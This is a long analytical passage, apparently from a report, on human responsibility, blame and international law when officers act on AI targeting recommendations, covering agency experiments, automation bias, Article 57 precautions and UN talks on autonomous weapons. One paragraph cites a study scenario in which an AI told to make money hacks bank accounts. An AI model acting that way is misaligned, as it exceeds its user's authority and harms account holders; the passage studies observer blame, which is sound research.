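In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent chose whether to give the victim a painful electric shock and earned €0.05 for each one. In the other, the commander chose and the agent obeyed. Agents rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they obeyed. They also estimated the time between their key press and a tone that followed it. Their average estimate was 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed, which would mean a weaker sense of agency under orders.

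Commanders rated their own responsibility at 81.5%, but their time estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders or only watched. Responsibility moved to the person who made the decision according to the ratings, but neither person had a strong sense of agency according to the binding measure, which is based on the time estimates. The bleaker conclusion, that the sense of agency disappears when one person decides and another acts, therefore depends on the binding measure, which is disputed.

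*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison between free choice and orders with Belgian military personnel. Civilian students gave shorter time estimates when they chose freely than when they obeyed. First-year officer cadets gave similar estimates in both conditions, apparently because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. Privates resembled the first-year cadets, while senior cadets, after about five years of training, resembled the civilians.

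Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training may restore a sense of agency by stressing accountability. However, they did not follow the same cadets over time, and junior and senior cadets' estimates under free choice did not differ statistically significantly. The senior cadets' sense of agency also fell when they obeyed orders, to about the level of the other groups. If training did help, it helped more with free decisions than with obedience, although the senior cadets' brains responded more strongly than the others' to the tone that followed an ordered act.

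In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), 48 civilians ordered a person or a simple robot to give shocks, or passed on the experimenter's orders to a person. Participants felt most responsible when they commanded the robot (86%), less when they commanded a person (76%) and least when they relayed orders (56%). Users of a machine that only carries out their decisions may thus feel more responsible than they would if they commanded a person, perhaps because they have nobody to share the blame with.

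People who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks, with a correlation of −0.39, perhaps mostly because considerate people both feel more responsible and hurt others less. The same participants felt more responsible when they commanded the robot than when they commanded a person, but they ordered about 22.5 shocks out of 60 in both cases, so making operators feel more responsible may not make them more restrained.

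Formal permission to refuse may also have less effect on soldiers than on civilians. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, told 53 Belgian officer cadets and 56 civilians that they could refuse orders to give shocks. The cadets disobeyed less often than the civilians. When they disobeyed to spare the victim, their time estimates suggested a weaker sense of agency than the civilians had.

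### Acting on a machine's advice

In the pilot study *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 Belgian cadets played drone operators. Each saw a radar grid with groups of ten allied soldiers and, in most trials, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. In the hard trials, attacking put 10, 20 or 30 allies at risk, with a 10% to 50% chance of death. If 20 allies had a 40% chance of dying, for example, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire was better.

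The cadets worked with basic visual aids alone, with an added scale showing the risk to allies, or with a yes-or-no recommendation. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their own responsibility at an average of 84 with the basic aids, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the risk information alone may account for much of the drop.

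Binding did not change with the machine's help. It was weaker in the hard trials than in the easy ones, although the researchers had expected the reverse. The cadets also attacked about equally often with each kind of help, but the machine had little room to change their behaviour because they were already close to its answer. They attacked in 54% of the 15 hard trials, and someone who always minimised expected losses would attack in seven or eight of them.

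Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, added time pressure and risks to civilians. They gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on each attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. Felt responsibility averaged 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was also slightly lower with 4 seconds (70.8) than with 15 (73.3), and this difference was larger in morally difficult trials.

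Salatino and colleagues' results do not establish their prediction that time pressure would make people rely more on the AI. The only significant effect they report on the decisions themselves came from the type of trial. People under time pressure can feel less responsible simply because they had less time to think, and they may be right.

The table puts all these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

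| Study | Situation | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018 | Chose freely | 89 |
| | Ordered another person | 82 |
| | Obeyed an order | 41 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2022 | Ordered a robot | 86 |
| | Ordered a person | 76 |
| | Relayed an order | 56 |
| Salatino and colleagues, 2023 | Basic aids only | 92 |
| | Machine showed the risk | 86 |
| | Machine recommended an action | 79 |
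| Salatino and colleagues, 2025 | No AI | 88 |
| | AI recommended an action | 85 |

Advice from a machine lowered felt responsibility by 3 to 13 points, while obeying a person lowered it by 48. The tasks differed too much for exact comparison, since the shocks were real and the attacks were not. But the gap suggests a practical risk if a commander lets staff know that they must follow the software, because its advice then becomes an order and they may come to feel like people who obey orders.

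### Distance and the moral buffer

Cummings (2006) proposed in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", creating psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. Cummings thought the danger was greater when users see the interface as a legitimate authority.

Drone crews may be thousands of kilometres from the people they kill, but they can also watch a person for days, see the strike on video and then assess the bodies. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 drone operators by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues,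 4.3% reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder, a lower rate than in most studies of troops returning from deployment.

These figures count against the idea that a screen makes killing painless. They don't refute Cummings, because long shifts also cause distress, and a distressed pilot may not feel responsible. The debate also runs together three kinds of distance:

- **Distance from the victim** depends on what the operator sees as well as on kilometres. A drone pilot may see more of a victim than an artillery crew a few kilometres away.
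- **Distance from the decision** grows when someone else chooses the target. A drone pilot who fires on a commander's order is close to the victim in one sense but has not made the main choice.
- **Sharing the decision with a machine** can happen at any distance. An officer who approves a name and a score makes a choice, but may never see the person and may regard the choice as partly the software's.

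In the 2022 shock experiment, every participant saw the victim's hand twitch on live video, yet their sense of responsibility varied by 30 points with their place in the chain of command. A clear view of the victim therefore does not guarantee a strong sense of responsibility, but it can still affect decisions. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021), Air Force cadets and civilian students controlled a simulated drone. They were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five when that person had a higher social value, especially in a military scenario.

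Studies of civilians who handed choices to machines offer better evidence for the buffer. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the recipient, and those who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, in which participants behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. According to Scientific American, cheating was especially common when people could give instructions without explicitly asking the AI to cheat.

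That last finding suggests a danger for targeting software. A commander can ask for "more targets by tonight" or lower a confidence threshold without explicitly asking for weaker evidence. But these participants could choose whether to involve a machine, and they were trying to earn small sums of money. Soldiers often don't have that choice. A study of working drone crews with and without AI recommendations would be a much better test.

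### Whom observers blame

Observers sometimes blame the machine more and sometimes the person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes two driving studies with opposite results. In one, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made a mistake, while in the other they blamed automated drivers more. Blame depends partly on what the machine did. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a user who tells an AI to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. This scenario is a poor model of most decision support, where the person sees the harmful action and approves it.

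In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar advantage. Observers seem to care whether the person departed from normal practice as well as from the machine's advice. If officers in a targeting cell normally approve the software's recommendations, approval could become a safe way to avoid blame.

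The content of the advice matters outside medicine too. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra), participants punished selfish behavior less if an adviser had recommended it and more if the person had ignored advice to be generous. They considered people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, but did not punish them more.

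James Walsh's *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015) is one of the few experiments with a military scenario. Respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when autonomous weapons were involved, and they also held the designers and programmers responsible. Walsh did not test how respondents would judge an operator who had followed or overruled a recommendation.

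In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), explainability alone did not increase blame for the AI, its developer or its user. Blame for developers was more closely tied to whether people thought the system was unfair, and blame for users to how harmful people thought the system was.

The 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how hard a real case can be to classify. A gunship crew killed 42 people at the hospital, which was run by Médecins Sans Frontières. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said that the aircraft's targeting system had first pointed to an empty field, so the crew looked for a building that matched a description and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew, who had recently seen it get the location wrong, overruled it and kept the hospital as their target.

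The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) treats the case as a moral crumple zone because nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems of people and technology that had led to the attack. It also warns of moral injury, a lasting psychological harm to operators who carry the blame for failures they only partly controlled. This harm may be worst for those who feel most responsible.

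### Whether expected blame changes decisions

Expected blame could push operators in either direction. Suppose an operator has no information beyond the recommendation, which is right with probability p. Following wrong advice brings blame F, and rejecting right advice brings blame R. An operator who cares only about avoiding blame will reject the advice when

(1 − p)F > pR

In the earlier example, a wrongful strike did 20 times as much harm as letting a launcher escape, so nobody should act on an unchecked recommendation from a system that is right 90% of the time. But if both mistakes bring equal blame, an operator trying to avoid blame will approve it. If a wrongful strike brings 100 times as much blame as an escape, the same operator will reject recommendations even from a system that is right 98% of the time, although approving them would do less harm on average.

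Whether fear of blame pushes officers to approve or reject strikes depends on which mistakes come to light. A strike on a school may make headlines, while nobody may ever connect an escaped launcher with the officer who rejected it as a target. This favours rejection and might help explain why Israeli personnel in one experiment were more reluctant to approve strikes on an AI's advice than on a human analyst's, though the experiment did not isolate fear of blame. But a force that records every rejection, demands a written reason for it and never reviews approvals encourages officers to approve.

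Some evidence suggests that accountability changes how people use automation. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students on a simulated flight task made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, telling them they would be accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This may reflect the kind of people they were rather than an effect of feeling accountable.

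Neither experiment attached worse consequences to one kind of mistake than to the other. To test the effect of expected blame directly, researchers could tell some operators they would have to defend every wrongful strike and others that they would have to defend every missed target, while giving both groups equally accurate advice. Nobody seems to have done this with military personnel. Until someone does, the claim that fear of blame makes soldiers defer to machines is no better supported than the claim that it makes them reject the machines' advice.

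## What the law requires of the human and who is liable

An officer's legal position depends on what the law required before the attack and what someone can prove afterwards, not on how responsible the officer feels or how much observers blame them.

### What counts as everything feasible

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. States usually read "feasible" as practicable at the time, given humanitarian and military considerations. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified the Protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty as customary law, which binds every state.

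The duty applies to those who plan an attack as well as to the officer who gives final approval. A commander who sets the number of targets and the time for reviewing each one is planning the attack.

How much checking is feasible depends largely on the harm a delay would cause. If drone video shows a launcher raising its missile, there may be no time to check again. But if software recommends striking a warehouse that has stood for 20 years, staff can usually get a recent image, compare the site with the list of protected buildings and find out who last verified the record. A high confidence score does not replace these steps when there is time to take them.

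AI can also raise the standard. Few armies could compare 10,000 target records with new satellite images by hand every week. A force that has software for this can no longer call the comparison impracticable, so failing to use the software may breach the duty.

The question is harder when commanders create the time pressure themselves. An officer with less than a minute per target may truthfully say that no further check was feasible. But the earlier arithmetic showed that a few dozen reviewers could have checked each target properly, and whoever staffed the targeting cell could have assigned them. Courts have given little guidance on this. Under the more convincing reading, feasibility depends on the whole plan, including whether there was a military reason for the pace. The need for surprise may justify striking hundreds of mobile launchers in the first hours of a war, but it is a weaker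 reason for rushing the review of a building that staff could have checked a month earlier.

### Relying on a system nobody can explain

The usual legal standard is that of a reasonable commander. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers apply a similar standard to verifying targets.

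A commander can meet that standard while relying on a system whose workings are hidden. Armies already act on the judgement of informants and sniffer dogs without being able to inspect how they reach it. The commander needs evidence of how often the system is right in similar conditions and how it tends to fail. A neural network tested last month on 5,000 vehicles in the same terrain may be easier to defend than a simple but untested checklist.

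Even if a system is reliable on average, an officer who can't see why it identified a particular vehicle as a target needs independent evidence about that vehicle. If an analyst mistakes a bus for a missile launcher because of its roof rack, an officer who hears the reason can reject it, but if a network makes the same mistake and displays only a score, the officer has no reason to evaluate.

The Protocol also requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. Neither rule sets a percentage for doubt, and the percentage a system displays may not measure how likely a target is to be real. The detector described earlier was "95% accurate", yet only 16% of its alarms were correct where real targets were rare. A reasonable commander should know which of these figures the system is displaying.

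The lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that decision-support systems have escaped regulation because armed forces present them as mere aids to a human. In their view, the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting, the systems' errors, and people's cognitive biases can together lead to violations, especially of the duty to take precautions.

Suppose software is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, and reviewers with enough time catch 60% of the errors. Out of 50 recommendations, one wrongful strike gets through. If commanders demand 500 recommendations instead, and haste cuts the share of errors caught to 10%, about 22 get through. Ten times as many recommendations, reviewed in haste, produce more than 20 times as many wrongful strikes, even though the software's error rate is unchanged.

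Others think existing law is enough because it binds people whatever tools they use, and an officer who approves a target without making a feasible check already breaks it. They add that new rules could discourage tools that reduce mistakes. Russia holds that existing law already governs autonomous technologies, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), while the United States prefers voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions. Defenders of Israel's practice also argue that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. This argument is weaker, because Dorsey and Bo doubt that a person who formally decides still exercises much judgement.

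Both sides accept that Article 57 applies. On the evidence so far, it seems strict enough to make it unlawful to approve a fixed building as a target in 20 seconds if nobody else has checked it. It is much less useful to a targeting cell that has to decide in advance how many sources or minutes of review each target needs, and outsiders can rarely find out how many a target got.

### Individual crimes

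Breaking the rule on precautions is not in itself a war crime. A prosecutor needs more, as the hypothetical clinic strike from the discussion of moral responsibility illustrates. In that example, the commander allowed a minute to review each of 300 targets, and an operator approved a strike on a clinic that a database still listed as an arms depot.

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, civilian objects or hospitals. The accused must normally have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The operator thought the building was a depot and so did not intend to attack a clinic, and this mistake is a defence even if it was careless.

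The case might be different if recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) were enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians in the Galić case. In 2009, ICC judges read their court's general rule on intent as excluding it, so an officer's guilt could depend on which court hears the case.

Even recklessness is hard to prove in cases of automation bias, because a reckless person has to be aware of the risk. An officer who thinks "this may be wrong, but I have no time" is aware of it. One who has stopped doubting the machine is at most negligent, so a stronger bias weakens the criminal case. Warnings about a system's error rate therefore matter legally as well as practically, because an officer who has signed a briefing stating that one entry in ten is wrong will find it hard to deny knowing of the risk.

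The commander knows more than the operator about the list as a whole. If 1% of its entries are wrong, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 strikes hits the wrong place. A prosecutor might argue that the commander therefore knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander aimed every attack at what they took to be a military objective, and that artillery officers also know some shells will miss. The defence would probably win, unless the commander knew which entries were unverified and struck them anyway.

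National military law covers more conduct. American service members can commit dereliction of duty through negligence, for example, so a court-martial could punish the operator for failing to make a check they should have made. That would make the person with the least control the easiest to convict. Developers are harder to convict, because under the ICC's statute someone who assists a crime is liable only if they did so for the purpose of facilitating it.

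### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be criminally liable for crimes they did not order. The prosecution has to show that the commander had effective control over subordinates who committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. This route to liability looks promising because "should have known" is a lower standard than intent.

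Command responsibility fails if the supposed wrongdoer is a machine. Software has no intent, so it cannot commit the crime that the commander was supposed to prevent, and nobody can punish it. Having a human operator between the commander and the machine does not change the result in the clinic case. The operator committed no war crime, so the commander has none to answer for, however poor the supervision was. Command responsibility applies more readily when people misuse the system. If reviewers knowingly approved civilians as targets, and the commander learned of this and did nothing, both the reviewers and the commander could be guilty.

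The closest precedent is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which also followed a database error. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six others. Commanders who use an AI system that passes on another agency's records would be in a similar position, at least until they have reason to know the records are bad.

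### State responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and a claimant does not have to prove a guilty mind or identify the person at fault. This solves much of the problem of many hands. In the clinic case, if the intelligence agency, the integrators and the commander all worked for the state, the state is responsible for their combined failures.

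The claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule. If the agency skipped a check that its own procedures required, that is strong evidence that it did not do everything feasible. If the clinic had moved in overnight, after a thorough check, there might be no breach and so no duty to pay. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can break the rule of distinction itself.

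Enforcement is the larger weakness. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, foreign courts usually grant states immunity, and American law bars most claims over combat. Governments often pay compensation without admitting liability. The United States did the same in 1996, when it settled Iran's suit over the airliner that USS Vincennes shot down and agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. After the Belgrade bombing, it paid $4.5 million to the families and the injured, and $28 million for the Chinese embassy building. No court ruled in either case on what the people involved should have checked.

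### Meaningful human control and its rivals

Because liability after a strike is so uncertain, many states and campaigners want to specify the human role beforehand. Their best-known term is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 began promoting in 2013. It means that a person must know enough about a use of force, and have enough time and power to control it, to be accountable for it.

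The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

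The clinic strike fails the tracking condition despite the operator's approval. The building had become a clinic, which would have mattered to everyone involved, but this did not change what the screen showed. A drone that breaks off its attack when an ambulance comes into view would better satisfy the condition, even with nobody at the controls. It is also doubtful that the strike meets the tracing condition, because perhaps nobody understood all of the system's relevant limits. The developers knew what the score meant, the integrators knew that the screen did not show the record's age, and the commander knew how little time reviewers had.

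Testers could measure tracking by changing one fact at a time, such as adding playground markings to an image, and recording whether the recommendation changes. Deciding whose reasons the system should track is harder. A commander may want 300 strikes by evening while the military lawyer wants fresh images, and a system can track only one of their reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven limit the tracking condition to relevant moral reasons, but the commander and the lawyer may disagree about which reasons those are.

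American policy instead requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement, unlike manual control, can come before launch, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon. This suits missile defence, where approving every shot could get the crew killed, but the phrase sets no minimum level of judgement.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" because, they argue, "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, then lets subordinates choose how to act. One officer could direct many drones this way without approving each movement. But mission command relies on subordinates who share the commander's understanding and answer for their own crimes. A machine cannot be held responsible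 for what it does, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several of mission command's principles only in some contexts.

| Term | Main users | What it asks of people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Red Cross, campaign groups | Enough knowledge, time and power to answer for a use of force | How much is enough |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Judgement suited to the weapon and situation | Whether any level is too low |
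| Control and human judgment | UN expert group, 2026 | Measures that keep the weapon's use lawful | Whether control before launch is enough |
| Meaningful human command | Hepworth and colleagues | Clear intent, limits and monitoring | Who answers if the machine misapplies the intent |

Critics object that all such terms hide disagreement. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a 20-kilometre square for two hours and attack any air-defence radar it finds. One government may think the officer exercised control by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Another may insist that a person approve each attack. Both could sign a text that requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase that UN negotiators used until 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks asked negotiators whether this wording allowed control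 only before a system selects its target.

By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment", but the new wording did not settle the disagreement. Greece could accept it, according to a United Nations transcript, because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked for "human" to qualify both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

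Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, maintains in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is largely right for individuals, who have a good excuse for what they could not control or foresee. The claim is too strong for states, which remain responsible for their forces with or without such control.

Concrete limits are harder to interpret away than any of these labels, because governments that dispute what "meaningful" means can still count a system's engagements. The UN group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed several measures: limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, a ban on the system significantly changing its own mission without human involvement, and a way to deactivate it in time.

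### The rules in force

Most of the rules written for military AI concern weapons that act by themselves.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of precautions | All states in armed conflict | Yes, whenever it informs an attack |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | No |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Yes |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No |

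Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing, trained operators and, for many of these weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are classed as semi-autonomous and generally don't need that approval. The directive has no rule about how the operator makes the selection, so a missile still counts as semi-autonomous if Maven proposes a building and an officer accepts it after ten seconds.

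Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to decision support. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement, require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, keep readable records of the system's reasoning, and conduct legal reviews of the software as a means or method of warfare. Of these measures, the records would help investigators most, because they would show what the officer saw and for how long. Naming one person could backfire if that person cannot control the pace of strikes.

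In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report based on the Washington Post's findings.

Congress has mostly asked for information. Under laws passed in 2023 and 2024, the Pentagon must tell Congress about changes to the directive and report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence act for fiscal 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, which could cover the models in targeting software. None of these laws sets a minimum standard for reviewing an AI-recommended target.

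The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states support, though China and Russia do not. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, and commits governments to training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. But it is not legally binding and has no procedure for checking compliance.

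The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft asked states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, so it left out software such as Lavender that only recommends targets. The clause would therefore have applied to people who supervise autonomous weapons but not to officers who approve a machine's list of targets, where the risk of automation bias may be greater.

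The chair later explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to qualify because it has an automatic mode, even when its crew approves every shot.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed stronger limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Unlike a tank, a bus can stop being a military target within hours, if it carries soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon. The same concern applies to advice from software. A building's use can change, as it did at Minab, so its record needs more recent verification than a tank's.

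The group of experts agreed on a weaker text in September. According to 谭, American and Russian diplomats got negotiators to remove several requirements on the last day: that systems work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review AI-identified targets before a strike. The review requirement bore most directly on co-decision. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the result a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

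The review conference in November did not start those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, it was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding. JURIST reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single opponent can block it.

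Suppliers can set limits much faster, through their contracts. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop the contract restrictions described earlier, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The Pentagon argued that the military should be free to use a tool it buys for any lawful purpose. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Both arguments have some merit. A private company is an odd body to set the rules of war, but it may know better than its customer where its product fails. A contract binds only the parties to it, so the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. A supplier may also be unable to see what happens on a classified network.

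## Interfaces, training and procedures that change how people decide

The law requires every feasible check, but armed forces decide what a reviewer sees, in what order, for how long and after what training. In the earlier accuracy model, changing one of these helps if people overrule more of the machine's wrong advice (d rises) or less of its right advice (f falls). Many measures improve one rate without changing the other, and most take time that reviewers may not have. Researchers have tested screen designs on simulated military tasks, usually with students. The evidence on the order of work comes mostly from civilian settings, and hardly anyone has measured the effects of staffing rules.

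### Showing the machine's reasons

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, a model of what software (the "agent") should display so that its user can supervise it. The model applies Endsley's three levels of awareness to the software instead of the battlefield. Suppose the software recommends one of two drones for a search. At level 1, the screen shows the current plan and its goal, such as sending drone A to save fuel. Level 2 adds the reasoning, for example that drone A burns less fuel even in a headwind. Level 3 adds the prediction that drone A will arrive in 12 minutes, and how uncertain that prediction is.

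*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who managed several unmanned vehicles. Participants used the agent's advice more accurately when the screen showed more of its reasoning, and they took no longer. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. Transparency generally helped, but the results varied with the task and how designers fitted the extra information into the display.

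*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger experiment that shows where the benefit comes from. The 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The screen always showed how much weight the software gave each factor, and in half of the missions it also showed the software's calculations, including which weather and terrain effects it had counted. The table covers the 64 students who saw no confidence labels, and its last row combines their acceptance and rejection rates using the accuracy formula.

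| | Weights only | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Overall accuracy | 81.8% | 86.5% |

Nearly all of the gain came from accepting correct advice. In practice missions without advice, these students had chosen correctly 84% of the time, so the software may have added nothing until they could see its reasoning. But seeing the reasoning did not help them catch the software's mistakes, even though the mistakes were visible. When the software had left out a rainstorm, for instance, the storm appeared on the map but not on the graph of the calculation. Students had to compare the two to notice the error, and a tidy graph may have made them think the software had already checked it against the map.

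If the students' rates stayed the same, seeing only the weights would let them improve on a system that was up to 83% accurate, and seeing the full reasoning would raise that limit to 89%. In either case, they would lower the accuracy of a 95% accurate system.

Explanations can also make people accept more wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from right advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants, mostly in civilian fields such as medicine. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps that marked the areas on which the AI based its suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but encouraged over-diagnosis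 when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. However, they also describe an experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which 731 people solved mazes. It suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check. This is a useful way to judge explanations on a targeting screen. A heatmap over a vehicle's roof shows where the model's evidence came from, but an officer still can't tell whether the vehicle is a launcher. A second photograph from another angle might let the officer tell within seconds. The explanations in the Israeli experiments described earlier may or may not have made answers easier to check.

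### Confidence and the age of the data

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether confidence labels help people judge when to check advice more carefully. Their other 67 students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, but these students did no better overall than those without labels. When the software was highly confident, they accepted more of its correct advice (91%, against 87% when it was somewhat confident) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64%, against 74%).

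The accuracy formula suggests why. On the "somewhat confident" missions, following every recommendation would have been right 60% of the time, and the students were right about 82% of the time. On the "highly confident" missions, the figures were 90% and about 88%. The students' checking greatly improved accuracy when the software was less confident and slightly reduced it when the software was highly confident. In a targeting cell, this could justify spending more time on doubtful recommendations, but not approving the others unchecked, because a wrongful strike does so much harm.

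People may also treat a low confidence score as an instruction to reject the advice. In an experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft saw a confidence score for each piece of the computer's advice. They followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the computer's average reliability, but many reported doing the opposite of the advice whenever confidence was low, even though it could still be right.

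No confidence score can reflect a change that is missing from the data, such as the clinic's move in the earlier example. Suppose 3% of the buildings in an area change use each year. A one-year-old record is then wrong about 3% of the time, and a ten-year-old one about 26%. A screen that showed "last verified ten years ago, about a one in four chance of change" beside the match score would give the reviewer a reason to request a new image. Software that kept the file from moving forward until someone had verified the record would be safer still, since the students missed errors that were in plain view. This would cause delays, and a force would need an exception for urgent cases, which people under pressure might then use routinely.

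### Pointing out what the operator missed

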